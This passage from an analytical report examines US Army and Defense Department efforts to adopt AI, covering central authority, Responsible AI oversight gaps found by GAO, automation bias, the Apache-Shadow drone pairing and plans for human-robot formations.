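| RAND, National Defense Research Institute, 2019 | Defense Department AI | A central office without enough authority or money | Match authority and resources to the task; write five-year plans with metrics |
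| Clayton and colleagues, center not named, 2026 | Defense Department digital acquisition | No single owner, current strategy or way to measure progress | Give one senior leader the policy and the strategy |

The agreement carries less weight because RAND produced all three studies, and two of the Arroyo study's six authors, James Ryseff and Kristin Warren, also worked on the 2019 assessment. But the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) independently found similar problems. It reported in November 2024 that late policies had left the role of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) unclear and caused confusion with the chief information office.

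The CDAO replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022. It reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it under the research and engineering chief. In November 2023, according to GAO, leaders replaced the AI strategy that RAND had criticized. They have been less successful at giving one office lasting authority.

The PAI proponent that Arroyo proposes would change very little if it had as little authority over other offices as the Army's chief data officer has. It would need at least a list of what every unit buys, and probably some control over renewals. Clayton and colleagues found that department leaders had issued many directives on data and digital acquisition but hadn't followed up on or enforced them. They also concluded that reluctance to share data across organizations was generally a bigger obstacle than technology.

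Clayton and colleagues found that funding for digital infrastructure and applications was unreliable. A program of record at least has a budget line, while other tools depend on whatever money their users can spare that year. That is risky for AI, which costs money for as long as the Army uses it. But a permanent budget line also makes it easier to keep paying for a tool that no longer works.

### Who checks that AI works and that soldiers use it responsibly?

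On the software acquisition pathway, users and the sponsor, the organization that requested the software, judge at least once a year whether it has been worth the investment, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Software Acquisition*. Users know whether a tool saves them time, but they may not notice rare errors or a slow decline in accuracy. The sponsor may be reluctant to admit that its request was a mistake. Programs also send data to the Department of Defense twice a year, but the department uses it to evaluate the pathway, not to oversee individual programs.

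Separate tests are therefore important. In its 2019 assessment, RAND advised the department to budget for testing in every AI project it funds. That advice is still sound because an annual survey of users would not reliably detect model drift.

The Defense Department uses the term "Responsible AI" for making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, the CDAO provides policy and guidance for this work, and the Army and other components carry them out with their own staff and money.

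Central coordination of Responsible AI was weak. The working council in charge of it didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings. Officials from four components said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Defense Department's 2022 plan were unfinished.

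Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the CDAO's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the office's reorganization. GAO had already asked the department to define its AI workforce and set a timeline for doing so, and still listed the request as open in September 2025.

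These findings concern the whole department. The Army comes in directly through GAO's survey of 10 components, each of which answered questions about one use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the main results:

| Question about the chosen use of AI | Result |
|---|---|
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
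| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Has the component set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | 9 of 10 |

The published totals don't show which answers came from the Army. Even if they did, one example would reveal little about the Army's other AI projects, and the department as a whole had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The survey also dates from the summer of 2025. Still, it is worrying that three components didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project they had chosen to describe.

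Bot Mutiny reports an Air Force respondent's complaint that companies revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Purchasing affects oversight because the Army can inspect only what its contracts entitle it to see. A central buyer could demand access to this information for every unit at once.

It is unclear how much the CDAO's vacancies affect the Army. The Army carries out its own part of the policy, so a strong Army team could make up for a weak central office, but GAO's staffing figures don't cover that team. Meanwhile, pressure to move quickly has increased. Hegseth's strategy, which Courtney quotes, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

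GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email, and EconoTimes reported later in October that both were still open.

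## What must change before soldiers can work with AI?

The Army can buy an AI tool on good terms and test it properly but still get little from it, because soldiers may have no time to learn it or no reason to trust it. In *One Team, One Fight* (RAND, July 2025), Wong and colleagues examine what difficulties the Army might face when it pairs people with AI algorithms for specific combat tasks, and how it could overcome them. This pairing, called human-machine integration, includes both software that advises a staff and robots that move with a platoon.

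Arroyo probably produced the study for the Army, but RAND's summary doesn't mention a center or a sponsor. The title implies more than one volume, but RAND doesn't appear to have published a second.

It makes sense to ask whether soldiers trust AI with specific tasks, because the general question is too broad to answer. A soldier might reasonably trust software to choose a supply route but not to pick out enemy vehicles. RAND's summary doesn't list its recommendations, but the Army's attempts at human-machine integration give a good idea of the problems the recommendations would have to solve.

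### Is a machine like a member of the squad?

Wong and colleagues note that soldiers in the best small units know each other well enough to identify a comrade at night by outline and walk, and that the best staffs learn what their commander wants. This familiarity takes time to develop, so a machine that drives well in city traffic won't necessarily fit smoothly into a unit. The researchers expect civilian experience to help, but only after a lot of adaptation to military conditions.

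This argument for practice is convincing, because a squad that has spent months with a robot will know which slopes it can't climb and how long its battery really lasts. The comparison is less useful for judging how much soldiers should rely on a machine.

What a soldier learns about a comrade usually stays true because people change slowly, but a software update can change a tool's behavior overnight. The software acquisition pathway requires regular updates. Software can also fail in ways that no person would. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) recounts how U.S. Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by pretending to be trees and by hiding in cardboard boxes, which a human sentry would probably have noticed moving.

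A good record is normally a reason to check a colleague's work less often, but the same habit can be dangerous with software. *From Reliability to Fit*, which the Army War College published, cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching for mistakes. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output automation bias. Some invented numbers show how it could work:

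| | Less reliable system | More reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors in 1,000 outputs** | 100 | 20 |
| **Share of errors the operator catches** | 90% | 20% |
| **Errors that get through** | 10 | 16 |

The better system makes a fifth as many errors, but more errors get past the operator. This result depends on how far the operator's attention falls. If the operator still caught half of the better system's errors, 10 would get through, the same number as with the worse system, and the operator would have far fewer corrections to make. The paradox may therefore not occur in every case, and the Army would have to measure it for each task.

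Human and AI advice also differ in accountability. When a sergeant gives bad advice, the commander can question them and hold someone accountable. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, warns that soldiers and commanders may unconsciously shift accountability to an AI system by telling themselves that it recommended or confirmed their choice. A confident, precise answer makes this easier because it looks authoritative.

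The Army has studied trust for some time. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes a simulation in which researchers and cadets studied trust and cohesion between crews and AI agents. The title is misleading because software cannot trust soldiers, but the researchers had a sensible aim. They wanted to calibrate soldiers' trust by changing the interface, the agent's behavior, and when and how much the agent communicates. More recently, Mezzacappa's *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (2025) presented an Army behavior laboratory's work since 2023 on measuring soldiers' trust in units that include robots.

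A trust score means little by itself because high trust is bad when the machine is wrong. Researchers also need to record how often soldiers accept wrong answers and reject correct ones, since soldiers could make both mistakes often even with a robot they like.

### A decade of pairing helicopters with drones

The Army has already tried to pair people with machines on a large scale to find targets for Apache attack helicopters. Steckler saw some of this as an Army aviation officer.

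Early teaming of crewed aircraft with drones went well. In Iraq in 2006, an aviation brigade teamed Apaches with a mix of armed and unarmed drones, which could watch an area continuously and relay radio messages beyond the line of sight. The brigade's commander, A.T. Ball, said missions succeeded 80 percent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 percent when they worked together. If that is right, teaming prevented up to three-quarters of the failures. But these are one commander's figures, and the teams may have flown different missions from the aircraft that worked alone.

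In 2014 the Army started putting Apache helicopters and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command. The Shadow was supposed to scout for the Apache pilots. It could mark a target remotely while the Apache stayed behind cover and fired, and an Apache pilot could take control of the drone. Army leaders chose the Shadow partly because they already knew it, and they regarded the arrangement as a stopgap after retiring an old scout helicopter.

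Steckler reports that the pairing soon turned out not to make units more effective. The Shadow was becoming obsolete, and the pairing had other practical problems. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed to combat because they had more reliable ways to find the enemy. The Army still kept the program until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. An Army publication was still praising the idea in 2024, months after the Army had announced that it would end the program.

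Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who persist and report success, and the lack of any channel for junior leaders to report problems. This does more to explain why the failure lasted so long than why it happened, since an obsolete drone might have disappointed even a candid organization. The Shadow was also remotely operated and had little of what people now call AI. Still, if the Army took a decade to give up on a drone whose faults its crews could see, it may have even more trouble with software whose errors are hard to notice.

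The case supports Wong and colleagues' warning that integration is hard, but it complicates their comparison with cohesive units, because a close-knit team can be very good at defending old habits. The Army did try to build cohesion. An officer in the first squadron to deploy with Shadows said the unit was moving drone operators toward "a gun pilot mentality". Steckler thinks that was the mistake, because the operators had to fit into the pilots' way of fighting when the whole unit should have looked for a new one.

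Steckler's remedies therefore concern people and incentives. He wants the military to recruit technically skilled people as fighters as well as headquarters staff, reward candid feedback and drop failed projects quickly. These changes would be hard to carry out. A commander who reports that an expensive system doesn't work takes a career risk, and encouragement from the Pentagon alone won't remove it.

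Steckler also argues that preparing units better would not be enough. He lists eight kinds of barrier, including technical limits, industrial capacity and testing as well as organization and culture. The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and training the crew would not close that gap. Even in Ukraine, every drone still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew, so for now much of the benefit of AI comes from giving pilots better tools. Steckler cites an estimate that AI guidance raises the share of drones reaching their target from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes are still imprecise.

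### Putting robots into Army units

The Army now plans to go beyond pairing one helicopter with one drone. Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, who led the Army's rapid capabilities office, argued in C4ISRNET's *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023) that soldiers fight in formations, not as individuals, so the Army should integrate machines at that level too. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* describes these formations as a mix of soldiers and robotic and autonomous vehicles, and covers an experimental robotics platoon that tests them. In March 2024, infantry soldiers used a four-legged robot in one of these experiments during Project Convergence, a large Army exercise.

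The main purpose of using robots is to keep soldiers out of the most dangerous moments. In Defense One's *The Army wants AI to take physical risk off of its soldiers* (2025), Gen. James Rainey, then the head of Army Futures Command, said a robot could, for example, clear a building or lay a line charge, a string of explosives that blasts a path through an obstacle. He wanted "no blood through first contact" and said the hard part was working out how to fit robots into formations.

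Some of the obstacles are practical. One officer told DVIDS, the military's media service, that the Army still had to test whether robotic combat vehicles could keep pace with a brigade. If they can't, soldiers have to slow down or leave them behind. Someone also has to charge, repair and transport each robot, and its operator may need protection while looking at a screen. A robot that keeps one soldier from facing the enemy's first shot could take two others away from their jobs. The Army therefore needs to compare whole platoons with and without robots, keeping the number of soldiers the same, to see whether the robots help overall.

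Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* reported that the Army planned to field the platoon in fiscal year 2027, with versions for armored and infantry units. That fiscal year began on October 1, 2026, but it is unclear whether the platoon is on schedule.

The Army has since reorganized around autonomous systems. A memo dated October 1 ordered the vice chief of staff to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). At least part of this command already existed as the Futures and Concepts Command, which the Army redesignated, according to *LaNeve to industry* (Sampson, 2026). In the same week, *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that the Army was also creating units to experiment with autonomy.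 These units may speed up the earlier plan or replace it.

Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, pointed out that Coco robots already deliver goods and said, "surely your Army can figure this out." The comparison is encouraging about the machinery, but Wong and colleagues are right to be cautious about such reasoning, because delivery robots don't face jamming or gunfire and make most of their trips in places their makers chose. Steckler makes a similar point about Waymo's self-driving cars, which keep to roads the company has validated and still get help from remote human operators.

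The Army is creating a job for robotics technicians, who will advise commanders on how best to use autonomous systems during operations, according to Fletcher (2026), in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*. This small change may be the most promising one, and it fits Steckler's advice to put technical skill in fighting units. A technician could have told an Apache squadron early on that its Shadows weren't worth taking. But its crews had evidently worked that out themselves, so technicians will need a way to report bad news above their own commander, as well as the knowledge to recognize it.

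### Units that aren't built to use data

More soldiers will probably use AI as software on a staff computer than in robots, though robots get most of the attention. Many units aren't ready for the software either. In *The Army wants its units to use more data*, Myers (2026) reported in November that many units were not built to work with more data. Army and industry speakers still thought AI might help intelligence move faster between higher and lower headquarters.

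In an Army exercise described in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, many staff members hadn't trained on the data tools and didn't want to learn them during the exercise. One officer liked a tool but said, "I don't have time to figure out a new tool." This was reasonable, because a staff officer in the middle of an operation has to use whatever works immediately. Staff have to learn the tools beforehand, and commanders have to take the time for that from other training.

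The same account recommends sending specialist data teams to units that already know something about data. Those units would make the fastest progress and could produce examples for the others. But the least prepared units would get help last, and the Army could mistake the success of its best units for evidence that the tools work everywhere.

AI could also change how many people a staff needs. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a staff of 14 students with a team of two students and several AI agents. Both groups did mission analysis, the step in which a staff studies its orders and situation before it develops a plan. The agents drafted documents, including the intelligence preparation, an analysis of factors such as the enemy, terrain and weather.

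Such a comparison can show whether two people with AI produce the documents faster or better, but it can't easily show what the other 12 would have learned by doing the work. Staff officers who have studied the ground themselves may notice more quickly when the plan stops making sense. That knowledge is close to what Wong and colleagues admire in the best staffs. An Army that cut its staffs after a quick test could lose it without noticing. A fairer test would continue into the operation, give both teams an unexpected change and compare how well they respond.

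Intelligence work has its own risks. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists confirmation bias and recency bias along with automation bias among the tendencies that users need to understand. Confirmation bias is favoring evidence that fits what one already believes, and recency bias is giving too much weight to the latest information. If an agent drafts the enemy's most likely plan first, analysts may spend the rest of their time finding reports that agree with it. Agents built on the same platform might also repeat an error in different documents, making it look independently confirmed.

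AI could reduce these biases if a staff used it differently. Analysts could write down their own estimate before seeing the AI's, then use the AI to look for evidence against both. The Army would have to make this part of normal procedure, because it takes longer and a staff in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.

Soldiers also need to keep the skills that the software replaces. *From Reliability to Fit* warns that people who rely on AI can lose cognitive skills and find them hard to regain when they need them. If an enemy cut a unit's communications, its soldiers could suddenly need those skills. Regular exercises without the AI would help soldiers keep them and give commanders a baseline to compare it with.

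CSET advises treating the human and the machine as a single system with its own capabilities and limits. For the Army, that would mean testing a tool with ordinary, tired soldiers who have had only the training their unit can provide. Developers' demonstrations would probably show better results, but they would be a poor guide to what happens in the field.
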